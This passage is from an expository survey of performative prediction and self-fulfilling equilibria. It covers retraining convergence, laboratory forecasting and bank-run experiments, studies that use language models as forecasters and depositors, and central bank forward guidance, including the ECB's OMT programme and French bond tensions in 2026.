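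Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks any of the required properties, even when people hardly react to the model. In one example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is yθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. But because the loss is linear in θ, retraining sets θ to −1 after any positive outcome and to 1 after any negative one, so it alternates between the extremes even if ε is 0.001.

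Even when εL/m is 1 or more, at least one stable model exists if the possible models form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite. Like the theorem of 1954, this weaker result does not determine how many stable models there are or whether retraining reaches any of them.

Stable models are also close to optimal ones if people react weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Kε/m, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the bank example this bound is 3, which rules nothing out because all forecasts lie between 0 and 1. If only a tenth of depositors believed the forecast, the bound would be 0.3.

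### Strong feedback and generated text

A company can make retraining converge under strong feedback by adding a penalty for large predictions. In Hardt's linear model, where b is the strength of the feedback, a penalty of δ widens the condition for convergence to |b| < 1 + δ. Suppose the time people spend watching a video equals its quality q plus three times the predicted time, with both times measured relative to the average. Without a penalty, retraining diverges, and the only prediction it would leave unchanged is −q/2, which ranks the best videos last. With a penalty of 4, retraining converges to q/2, while the actual time is 2.5q. These predictions rank the videos correctly, which may be all the platform needs, but they are a fifth of the actual times.

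If feedback is positive but weaker than one for one, retraining converges without a penalty. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how a platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining eventually settles on quality, but slowly, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions generated. If 90% of the training text in each round comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human text, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of human text shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all old data and add new text in the same proportions, the gap shrinks much more slowly. After t rounds it is roughly proportional to 1/t^0.1, so halving it requires multiplying the number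 of rounds by about 1,000. People who average past outcomes converge at the same rate when b is 0.9. With no fresh text, every model is stable, so the model stays as it began.

These calculations assume unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly. Real training samples can miss rare expressions, and a model trained on its own output may then stop producing them.

### Calibrated forecasts that are as bad as any

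The retraining condition rules out abrupt reactions to predictions, although these are common. Schools often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so outcomes can jump at the cutoff. Perdomo's 2025 result on accurate predictions allows for such jumps. Accuracy here means calibration, so an event forecast at 70% happens 70% of the time. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many groups of people at once.

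The method treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Known algorithms keep the average error small against any such opponent, so they work on a public that reacts. One of them scores every possible forecast using past errors at similar forecasts. The score is positive if those forecasts were too low and negative if they were too high. The algorithm chooses a forecast with a score of zero, or an extreme forecast if none scores zero. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n rules used so far at random for each new case. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

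The result requires that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts influence only outcomes, not the characteristics the forecasts are based on. It does not require continuity. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo also proved that forecasts calibrated in this way are performatively stable.

Such forecasts can still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's construction, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the errors cancel. As the two forecasts move closer together, no continuous test of calibration can distinguish them, so the mixture passes every such test.

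Its squared error is about 0.25, close to the maximum of 0.2501, which occurs at forecasts of 49% and 51%. A forecast of zero would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

Retraining leads toward the bad forecasts. After a forecast of zero, the observed rate is 1%, so the next forecast is 1%, the one after that is 2%, and so on. The forecast reaches 50% after 50 rounds and then alternates between 50% and 51%. Learners here approach the least accurate forecast from every starting point, whereas in the bank example they move away from it. The fact that people or algorithms can learn an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that it is a good one.

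### Mixtures of models under online learning

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended the guarantee to models that influence people's characteristics as well as their outcomes, again without assuming continuity. It used regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero whatever data arrive.

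Suppose a company uses such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is stable, up to an error no larger than the algorithm's average regret. The algorithm performed almost as well as any single model on data that its own models produced. Those data are a fair sample of what the mixture will produce, so on average the mixture also performs almost as well on its own data as any single model would. With a convex loss and standard gradient methods, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and faster if the loss is strongly convex.

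If all drivers take a road when its forecast share of traffic is below one half and avoid it otherwise, no single forecast is stable. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 100%. If the forecaster starts at 50% and then retrains on all past outcomes, the forecasts are 50%, 0, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and so on, and they settle at 50%. The road still alternates between full and empty, and the mixture of these forecasts becomes stable only in the sense that no fixed forecast would have had a smaller error on the same traffic.

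Stable mixtures of models exist even where no single model is stable, and learners can find them even when a single stable model is hard to compute. But allowing mixtures also adds equilibria. If a coin toss decides each day whether the bank's model forecasts 0 or 1, the forecast is right every day, whatever the coin's odds. This mixture is stable, and the coin toss is a sunspot supplied by the forecaster.

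### Several predictors at once

Drivers may use several navigation apps, each trained on traffic that the others influence. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes such systems with a matrix. Each entry is an upper bound on how far one predictor's best model moves when another predictor's model changes by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which repeated feedback multiplies errors in the long run. If it is below 1, exactly one stable combination of models exists, and retraining converges to it.

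Suppose a change in app A's model shifts app B's model by four times as much, while a change in B's model shifts A's by only 0.2 times as much. An error of 1 in A becomes an error of 4 in B and then 0.8 in A, so the error grows at first but shrinks by a fifth every two rounds. The spectral radius is about 0.89, so retraining converges. An earlier condition, which combined all the influences into one number, could not have shown this because that number would be about 4. Weak influences can also add up. If each of four apps has an influence of 0.4 on every other, the spectral radius is 1.2.

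When the spectral radius is above 1, no general guarantee is possible. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy systems just above this threshold in which every learner's losses accumulate at a steady rate for a time, even if the learner sees all the predictors' data. With a spectral radius of 1.01, this lasts for at least 50 rounds. They do not claim that all systems above the threshold behave this way. The matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction, so the crop market with b = −2 has a spectral radius of 2 even though it has one equilibrium, which farmers find by averaging.

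The entries are also hard to measure, because they depend on how one predictor would respond to models that another has never used.

Farina and Perdomo showed that if every predictor uses a no-regret algorithm and losses are bounded, the history of the predictors' joint choices forms a stable mixture, no matter how strong the influences are. The guarantee compares each predictor with the best fixed model over the whole period, so the models can keep changing.

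### Which stable model results

The guarantees differ in whether they leave anything to select.

| Result | Main requirement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues, retraining | εL/m below 1 | One stable model, which retraining reaches |
| Perdomo and colleagues, existence | Convex loss, bounded set of models, finite ε | At least one stable model, with no method of reaching it |
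| Perdomo, calibration | Forecasts influence only outcomes | A stable mixture, perhaps one of many |
| Farina and Perdomo, online learning | No regret, bounded loss | A stable mixture, perhaps one of many |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, several predictors | Spectral radius below 1 | One stable combination, which retraining reaches |

When several stable models or mixtures exist, none of these results determines which one a learner will reach. In the bank example, the outcome depends on whether the first forecast is above or below 50%.

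If only accuracy counts, choosing the optimal model instead still leaves two candidates, because forecasts of 0 and 1 both have no error. The bank could use a loss that counts withdrawals, which would make 0 the only optimum. But retraining cannot find this optimum, since the withdrawals in any dataset are the same whichever forecast the bank compares with them. The bank would have to learn how depositors react to forecasts it has not yet published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review methods that do this by trying out different models, and warn that small local adjustments can end at a poor model. A bank that tried out a high forecast could start a run.

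## Laboratory experiments on how expectations coordinate

Researchers can test a forecast in a laboratory without risking a real bank. They also set the fundamentals themselves, so they know that a signal that moves outcomes is not an unmeasured fundamental. Ruling this out is the main difficulty with field data on sunspots. Economists have used laboratory experiments since the early 1990s to see which equilibrium people reach when there are several, and whether learning theory predicts it.

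### Markets made of forecasts

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, subjects forecast a price but do not trade. A computer calculates the price that would result if traders acted on those forecasts, and subjects earn more the closer their forecasts are to that price. A price far from equilibrium therefore reflects subjects' expectations rather than trading mistakes.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two such markets. According to a 2004 draft, 78 people took part, in 13 groups of six. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, set out the design in detail. Each market ran for 50 periods, and apart from small random shocks the price in the first kind was

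price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3),

so a higher forecast raised the price, as for shares. In the second kind it was

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast),

so a higher forecast lowered the price, as in Muth's crop market. The only self-confirming forecast is 60 in both. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing.

Under negative feedback, people typically reached 60 within ten periods. Under positive feedback, prices went through long swings around 60, and some markets were still swinging at the end.

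E-stability does not predict this difference. The slope b is about 0.95 in one market and −0.95 in the other, both below 1, so people should be able to learn the equilibrium in either. The price would converge even if people expected the last price to recur, since its gap from equilibrium would shrink by a twenty-first each period.

The theory is more accurate about speed. With negative feedback, people who average past prices would remove about 98% of the initial gap as soon as they saw a second price. With positive feedback, more than four fifths of the gap would remain after 50 periods. But their forecasts would approach 60 from one side, whereas the subjects' forecasts overshot it.

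Prices overshot because subjects extrapolated. Under positive feedback, subjects raised their forecasts by an average of 0.67 for each unit of the latest price change, while under negative feedback they ignored the change. If everyone expected the last change to repeat in full, the price would oscillate around 60 in waves of about 29 periods, each half the size of the one before. At 0.67 the waves would die out much sooner, so the longest swings probably required stronger extrapolation by some subjects or new shocks that restarted them.

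The payments help explain why people extrapolated in only one of the markets. If the average forecast is 70, the price under positive feedback is 69.5, and someone who forecast 70 earns 1,294 of the 1,300 points. People who share a wrong forecast in that market therefore have almost no reason to change it. Under negative feedback the price is 50.5, and the same forecast earns nothing.

### Bubbles that grow too fast to be rational

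*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more volatile version that Hommes and colleagues had run in 2008. The slope was again 20/21 and the fundamental price 60, but subjects had to forecast two periods ahead, and the only ceiling on their forecasts was 1,000. They knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental price, but in five of the six markets the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The peak averaged about 790.

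The longer lead time makes extrapolation more destabilizing. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 61, and everyone always expects the latest rise to repeat in each of the next two periods. The price then rises to 62.9, 66.3, 72.4 and 83.6.

This market has other rational expectations equilibria, in which the price is 60 plus an amount that grows by 5% a period. The subjects were not in one of these, since four of the five bubbles grew significantly faster than 5% and about two thirds of the subjects made biased forecasts. Multiplicity in the strict sense therefore does not explain these bubbles. The subjects failed to settle at the unique non-explosive equilibrium, even though it is learnable by the usual test.

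Groups of only six people do not seem to explain the bubbles, since Hommes and colleagues later saw bubbles in groups of up to 100 forecasters. The short horizon matters more. Evans, Hommes, McGough and Salle (2022) built an asset market in which people plan over several periods, and found in theory and in the laboratory that longer horizons reduce both volatility and mispricing. People disagreed about the distant future, which kept them from coordinating on a wrong price. Experiments in which people forecast only the next period or two may therefore exaggerate how unstable such markets are.

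### Teaching people to follow a signal

Sunspots were harder to produce than bubbles. In *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*, Marimon, Sunder and Spear (1992) set up overlapping-generations economies in which people could, in theory, learn sunspot equilibria under some adaptive rules. The sunspot signal was a blinking square on the subjects' screens. Prices fluctuated with expectations only after subjects had experienced a series of real shocks and learned the resulting cycle, and even then coordination on the signal did not last.

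In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) got groups of five buyers and five sellers to follow an announcement. The traders had to share an understanding of what the announcement meant, which in practice required wording that pointed clearly to one of the available actions. They also followed it more reliably when they couldn't see each other's offers. The announcement always moved the outcome in a call market, where the organizer collects sealed bids and offers and clears them all at one price, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders see bids and offers as they arrive.

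A natural explanation for the second result is that traders in a call market have little besides the announcement to help them predict what others will do. In a double auction, they also see other people's bids, which are better evidence and soon reveal when a trader is ignoring the announcement.

Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019) tested learnability most directly, in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*. Groups of six participants played firms whose productivity depends on how many workers the other firms employ. Like the bank example, the model has three steady states. The low and high ones are E-stable, and the middle one is not. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna also show that an equilibrium in which the economy switches between the high and low states according to an announcement is E-stable.

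Some groups coordinated on the announcements, and others appeared to converge to the high or the low steady state. These are the outcomes that people can learn according to the theory. Everyone earned less in the low state than in the high one, so learnability did not keep groups out of a bad equilibrium.

Learnability in these models is a local property, and practice rounds helped the subjects start with beliefs close to the equilibrium. Duffy and Fisher, and Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, all used these rounds to condition subjects to follow the announcements. The practice gave subjects the starting beliefs that depositors in the bank example needed before rain could cause a run. The experiments therefore support the claim that people can maintain a belief in a signal once they have it, but they give much less support to the possibility, allowed by Woodford's learning model, that a faint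 belief grows by itself.

Fehr and colleagues (2018) came closest to showing that, observing sunspot behaviour without training subjects or recommending that they follow the signal. But their subjects played in pairs, and every equilibrium of the game gave the same payoff, so following the signal to any of them involved no loss. Outside the laboratory, nobody trains depositors to watch an unrelated signal such as the weather. They are more likely to respond to a signal that once accompanied real trouble, just as the blinking squares had accompanied real shocks.

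### When groups of ten run on a bank

In the bank-run experiments, subjects choose an action and see its payoff instead of making forecasts. *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures* (Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, 2011) reports eight sessions in Canada and China, each with ten depositors. The bank worked like Diamond's and paid r to depositors who withdrew early, except that nobody needed to withdraw. Its assets never lost value, so bad news about them could not cause a run.

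Waiting pays better if more than half the depositors wait when r = 1.33, or more than 70% when r = 1.54. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu call this required share the coordination parameter, and tested seven values of it for ten rounds each.

When the required share was 50% or less, all eight groups stayed at or moved to the outcome in which nobody runs. When it was 80% or more, all eight ended in a run. At 70% the groups diverged, with one rising from six people waiting to eight and another falling from eight to two.

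Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both learnable at each of these values, so E-stability cannot explain the pattern. The basins of attraction explain part of it, because a higher required share shrinks the basin of the waiting equilibrium and people's first guesses fall outside it more often. Those guesses also depend on earlier rounds. Six to eight subjects began by waiting when the 70% rounds followed easier ones, but three of the four groups began in a run and stayed there when the 70% rounds followed harder ones. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu report in the 2013 journal version that such path dependence persists.

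But basins do not explain everything, since the group that began with eight depositors waiting started on the right side of the line and the group that began with six did not. Subjects also gambled that others would wait. When a round had fallen one depositor short of the break-even number, subjects who could tell that withdrawing had paid better still chose to wait in the next round with an estimated probability of 56%. The probability was 14% when the round had fallen five short. Standard learning rules leave out such hopeful experimentation.

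Depositors at these banks also faced less uncertainty than depositors at real ones. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that runs were rare when subjects knew how many depositors would need their money, and frequent when that number was random.

### The same bank with more than eighty depositors

A group of ten already counts as large under every standard selection rule. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) tested this by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. They recruited 1,246 people and compared groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90 in the same bank game over 50 paid rounds.

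Before each round, everyone saw a random announcement forecasting either many withdrawals or few. It contained no information, unlike a central bank's announcement, and the subjects knew this. They had first played six practice rounds against robots that mostly followed the announcements. The announcement either changed at random each round or had an 80% chance of staying the same. The table shows what at least 80% of each group did in the last ten rounds.

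| Early payment and announcement | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78–90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54, random | 3 run, 2 follow the announcement, 1 waits | 4 run |
| 1.54, persistent | 2 run, 4 wait | 4 run |
| 1.33, persistent | 6 wait | 4 wait |

All 30 groups ended at an equilibrium that people can learn. None settled at the third equilibrium, where exactly the break-even share withdraws. People cannot learn that equilibrium, just as they cannot learn p = 1/2 in the bank example. This is good evidence that an equilibrium must be learnable for groups to settle at it, but the theory did not predict that groups of ten and groups of eighty would choose differently.

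With random announcements, small and large groups began similarly. In the first paid round, 68% of subjects in small groups and 64% in large ones withdrew, far above the break-even share of 30%. All the large groups then stayed in a run, while half the small ones got out of it at least part of the time, so how the groups began does not explain this difference.

In a group of ten, one person's choice changes the share of withdrawals by 10 percentage points, and a few people who risk waiting can lead the rest to wait too. In a group of 84, one person changes the share by about 1 point. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues formalized this explanation in a model. They also suggest that people in a large group are less sure what the others will do, and subjects' questionnaire answers supported this.

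No large group followed the announcements to the end, although one followed them for more than 30 rounds. After the announcement changed in round 39, too few of its members went back to waiting, and the group ended in a run. Even among small groups, only two of the twelve with the riskier payoff were still following the announcements at the end. An earlier experiment with groups of ten, *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019), found that depositors followed announcements only when neither waiting nor withdrawing was the obvious choice.

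The 2023 journal version concludes that when waiting is risky enough, the behavior of small groups does not predict that of large ones. This is a serious problem for the other sunspot experiments, which all used ten people or fewer. It also suggests that an irrelevant signal would not easily influence the thousands of depositors at a real bank. However, the experiment had only four large groups per treatment, and real depositors can talk to each other.

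At r = 1.33, all ten groups waited, although the beliefs assumed in global games would have led them to run. In that theory, people at the cutoff regard every share of withdrawals as equally likely. A depositor with those beliefs would expect about 1.29 from withdrawing and 1.08 from waiting, and would therefore withdraw. Risk dominance, a related rule that favours the safer equilibrium, also selects the run. The depositors were more optimistic about each other than the theory assumes, and their optimism proved right when waiting was only moderately risky.

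This does not refute global games themselves, because depositors in this experiment had no private information about the bank. Frank Heinemann and colleagues compared public and private information in a 2004 experiment on a similar game. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu report that subjects in that experiment acted once the fundamental passed a threshold, in much the same way under both kinds of information. The theory had predicted a unique pattern of behaviour only with private information.

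### Language models as forecasters and depositors

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of human subjects, partly because models are cheaper and partly because they may soon trade and manage money. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the positive and negative feedback market experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, keeping the instructions as close as possible to the originals.

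The models reproduced the main contrast, following trends under positive feedback and mostly ignoring them under negative feedback. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 periods to settle and GPT-3.5 about 25, while people needed ten or fewer. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced long swings, but GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. The match with human behaviour depended on the set-up, since GPT-4 did not converge in either market when it had access to only its latest round of reasoning. The models also differed less from one another than people do.

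Saxena and colleagues tried 15 newer models in the bubble market of 2008, with six copies of one model in each market. The results fell into three groups.

- Five models produced bubbles, four of them every time.
- Seven produced no bubbles but made systematic errors.
- Three (OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to people in the size and frequency of its bubbles, but its bubbles grew over 7 periods, compared with 16 for people's, and deflated more slowly. It produced no bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Saxena and colleagues infer that bubbles need forecasters who can extrapolate a curve but can't work out the fundamental price.

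Fourteen of the 15 models gave the same kind of outcome in every run. Outcomes varied again when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. About half of the 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six models produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. Some bubbles came after 25 quiet periods.

More skilled forecasters did not reliably calm the market. Forecasting 60 is correct only if the others do it too, and the more capable models adapted when the others did not. Placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini-3-Flash began at 60, earned little, and switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points a period, against 388 for the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points and made the bubbles form more slowly.

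The training data for some of these models probably included descriptions of the experiment. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions. All three models that settled at 60 showed some sign of recognizing the experiment or its result, but so did two that did not settle there. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this drives their findings, because none of the models had learned how high the human bubbles went. Still, possible recognition makes the models' settling at 60 weaker evidence of how they would forecast in an unfamiliar market.

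Models match people less well in experiments where they also trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders expected recent returns to continue even though the asset's fundamental value was constant, and extrapolated more strongly the further ahead they looked. If models agree with each other about the distant future, longer horizons may not steady their markets as they did markets of human traders.

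For bank runs there is only a narrow comparison. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the choices from a two-bank experiment like the one Arifovic, de Jong and Kopányi-Peuker (2023) ran with people in *Bank choice, bank runs, and coordination in the presence of two banks*. Depositors chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model chose the safer one more often, as people did. Its early withdrawals were frequent only when vulnerability was high. Adding worked examples to its instructions made its choices match people's less closely.

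Rajan and Ruaño compared only first-round choices, before anyone could learn from the others, and they gave the model no sunspot to follow. The model's choices also varied less than people's, and fewer of them were odd or seemingly unprofitable. Such choices mattered in the human groups of ten, because people who waited even though withdrawing had just paid more sometimes led the others to stop running.

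## Central bank announcements as a way to choose the equilibrium

When several equilibria exist, a public statement may be enough to determine which one occurs. Suppose depositors in the bank with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ expect 70% withdrawals, and an official then forecasts that nobody will withdraw. Depositors who believe the official don't withdraw. If 40% believe the forecast, about 47% of depositors withdraw, and if everyone then expects the last outcome to recur, withdrawals shrink round by round to zero. If only 30% believe it, about 55% withdraw and the run builds up again. The forecast succeeds if it moves beliefs into the basin of attraction of the forecast equilibrium. A forecast of 20% would fail even if everyone believed it, because only about 10% would then withdraw.

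A promise can do more than a forecast because it changes R itself. In Diamond's model, for example, the bank's promise to suspend payments changes R, provided depositors believe the bank would keep it.

### Forecasts of policy and commitments to it

Forward guidance is a central bank's public communication about its future policy, usually the path of its interest rate. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes Delphic guidance, in which the bank forecasts what it will do without promising anything, from Odyssean guidance, in which it commits to a future action.

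Commitment matters most when the interest rate is near zero. The bank can then stimulate spending by promising to keep the rate low after the economy has recovered, when its usual rule would call for an increase. Campbell and colleagues point out in their conference draft, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, that the bank will be tempted to break such a promise because the rule describes how it prefers to behave.

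An announcement of three years of low rates encourages spending if people read it as a promise, but can discourage it if they read it as a sign that the bank expects three years of weakness. Private forecasters in the United States have sometimes become more optimistic about unemployment after news of higher interest rates, which is hard to explain if they read the news as tighter policy. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attribute such responses entirely to Delphic guidance, meaning announcements that convey the bank's forecast. However, much of the movement in expected interest rates on announcement days remained unexplained, so some announcements may also have worked as commitments.

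### The European Central Bank's promise of 2012

In the summer of 2012, investors were demanding much higher interest from Spain and Italy than from Germany. A small example shows how high interest rates could be self-fulfilling. A government has to borrow 100 for a year, and safe investments pay 2%. Next year, there is an 80% chance that it can repay up to 120 and a 20% chance that it can repay only up to 106. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults and lenders recover 60. If investors expect full repayment, they accept 2%, and the government owes 102, which it can repay in either case. If investors expect a default in the bad case, they demand 12.5%. The government then owes 112.5, which is more than the 106 it can repay in the bad case, so it defaults in that case, as they expected.

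Now suppose a central bank promises to buy the government's bonds without limit whenever they yield more than 5%. The government will then never owe more than 105, which it can repay even in the bad case. Investors can work this out, so they lend at 2% and the central bank buys nothing.

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", as Milliken and Zaharia (2012) reported in *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act*. On 6 September, the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms. The bank would buy government bonds maturing in one to three years, set no limit in advance on the amount, and accept the same treatment as other creditors. Only countries that accepted strict policy conditions from the euro area's rescue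 funds could qualify. At a press conference that day, Draghi said that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium" of self-fulfilling expectations.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, used high-frequency market data to isolate the effect of these announcements. They estimated that Italian and Spanish two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points, while German and French yields did not change. The ECB had bought no bonds under the programme when Central Banking's *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits* described their working paper in 2014, and it has bought none since.

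The multiplicity argument predicts that yields will fall without any purchases, but an implicit transfer could also produce this result. In the example, if the government could repay only 101 in the bad case, it would default on even the lowest possible debt of 102, so investors would have good reason to demand more than 2%. They would still lend at 2% if they expected the central bank to buy their bonds at full value in the bad case. This guarantee would cost the central bank 8.4 on average, because it would lose 42 with a probability of 20%. But there is an 80% chance that the bad case doesn't occur, and an observer would then see yields fall while the central bank bought nothing.

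Brooks (2026), in *How the ECB Will Help France*, takes the second view and treats the programme as a bailout for countries with high debts. The programme's conditions were meant to prevent such a bailout. In *Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*, which presented the programme, Draghi called governments' adherence to their commitments a necessary condition for purchases. But if investors expected those conditions to improve public finances, the announcement changed expected fundamentals in another way too. Two-year German yields did not rise, as they might have if investors had expected German taxpayers to bear large losses, but they are a poor measure of costs that might arise much later. There is strong evidence that the promise lowered borrowing costs, but much weaker evidence on how much of the fall came from removing a bad equilibrium.

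### The programme of 2022 and the French bond market

*The Transmission Protection Instrument* (ECB, 2022) made this distinction a condition for acting. It allows the ECB to buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing conditions have deteriorated in a way "not warranted by country-specific fundamentals". The bank can buy bonds with maturities of one to ten years, again without a preset limit. The country does not need a rescue programme, but the ECB considers whether its debt is sustainable and whether it complies with European fiscal rules. The ECB would stop buying once the problem had durably eased, or if it concluded that the tensions were due to fundamentals.

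The ECB had never used this instrument when investors began selling French bonds in the autumn of 2026, according to Yang Chen (2026) in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 22 October the French ten-year yield reached 5.11%, about 1.74 percentage points above the German yield. Reuters reported in *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) that this was the widest gap since November 2011.

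France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, had said earlier that month that the turmoil did not yet call for the ECB's emergency instrument (APA, *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm*, 2026). Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor, made clear that Paris had to take the first steps (Euronews, *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?*, 2026). In mid-November the ECB was still attributing the gap to investors' perception of risk (Bentzien, *EZB*, 2026).

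A promise to act only against unjustified panic can rule out a bad equilibrium only if investors expect the ECB to recognize such panic. France planned to cut its deficit only from 5.4% to 5%, which obviously explains part of the yield gap. Fear of rising borrowing costs may have added to the gap, but we can't tell how much from yields alone. Brooks expects the ECB to help if the selling gets bad enough, and to create a new programme if the existing ones don't fit. If all investors were certain of this and expected early help, the gap should have been much smaller.

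### What an interest-rate path leaves open

The bond programmes promise a response to a bad outcome. Guidance that only announces a path for the interest rate does not, and it therefore leaves inflation undetermined. In the flexible-price economy, i(t) = E[π(t+1)], so a promised path fixes what inflation people must expect. Actual inflation can still be

π(t+1) = i(t) + δ(t+1),

where δ is any surprise that nobody can forecast, including a response to a sunspot. To exclude such surprises by the Taylor principle, the bank would also have to say how it would change the rate if inflation departed from the plan.

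With sticky prices, people may also be unable to learn the intended equilibrium under a long peg. Evans and McGough examined an experiment of Cochrane's in which the interest rate rises from zero to 2% for five periods, then returns to zero, and never responds to the economy. Many non-explosive paths are consistent with this policy. Cochrane selected the one that also stays bounded when followed back into the distant past, and Evans and McGough showed that this path is the fundamental solution. To make learning easier, they assumed that people already know how the announced rates affect output and inflation and have to learn only the average levels. In their simulation, a small initial error in those averages still grows and carries the economy away from Cochrane's path.

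With κ = 0.1, σ = 1 and β = 0.99 in the New Keynesian model, the largest eigenvalue of the T-map under a peg is 1.36, so errors reinforce themselves, but slowly. With a gain of 0.05 and quarterly data, an error takes nearly ten years to double, so a peg of a year or two is much less dangerous than an open-ended one. Evans and McGough also caution that their result could change if fiscal policy does not adjust to government debt.

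### The forward guidance puzzle

In the New Keynesian model with rational expectations, promises about distant interest rates have implausibly large effects. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named this the forward guidance puzzle in 2012. Suppose the central bank promises to cut its rate by one point for a single quarter. It holds the rate at its normal level until then, and people expect output and inflation to be normal afterwards. With the same three numbers as before, a cut this quarter raises today's output by 1%, but a promised cut three years from now raises it by 24%.

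Almost all of that 24% comes from what people expect others to do. A household that expected everyone else's spending and all prices to stay normal would increase its own spending today by only about 0.9%. If it expects others to spend more, it also expects a higher income. Firms that foresee higher demand raise their prices sooner, and the expected inflation lowers the real interest rate in every quarter before the cut. Each additional quarter before the cut adds another round in which these effects reinforce each other.

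One repair, from a 2020 model by Xavier Gabaix, is to assume that people's expectations shrink toward normal as they look further ahead. In a simple version, people act on only a fixed share of the departure from normal they should expect next quarter. The table shows the resulting percentage increase in today's output.

| When the one-quarter cut happens | Full foresight | Share of 85% | Share of 70% |
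|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| In one year | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| In two years | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| In three years | 24.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The effect stops growing with distance once the share falls below about 73%. Below that level, the economy also has only one non-explosive equilibrium under a pegged interest rate, because the feedback from expectations is too weak to sustain others. Strong feedback from expectations therefore causes both the puzzle and the multiplicity under a peg.

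Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford instead limit how many rounds of reasoning people go through. Someone who stops after one round expects nobody else to react, and so responds only to the interest rate. Evans and McGough regard this approach as complementary to their own, but note that it requires people to know the structure of the economy, as Guesnerie's eductive reasoning does.

Angeletos and Lian offered another fix in *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* (2018). In their model, people reason perfectly but doubt that everyone else has heard the announcement and will respond to it. The effect of a promise about the distant future depends on a long chain of beliefs about others' beliefs, so a little doubt at each link greatly weakens it. On this account, a central bank could strengthen its guidance by publicizing it more widely, though this would do little for people who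 don't think that far ahead.

Olivier Coibion and colleagues tested how far ahead households look by giving more than 25,000 Americans various figures for inflation and interest rates. Figures for interest rates this year and next strongly changed people's expectations, but adding figures for later years had no further effect. This is evidence against the full-foresight model. It fits both repairs, though, because participants had no reason to think that everyone else had seen the same figures.

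### Can people pay too much attention to public information?

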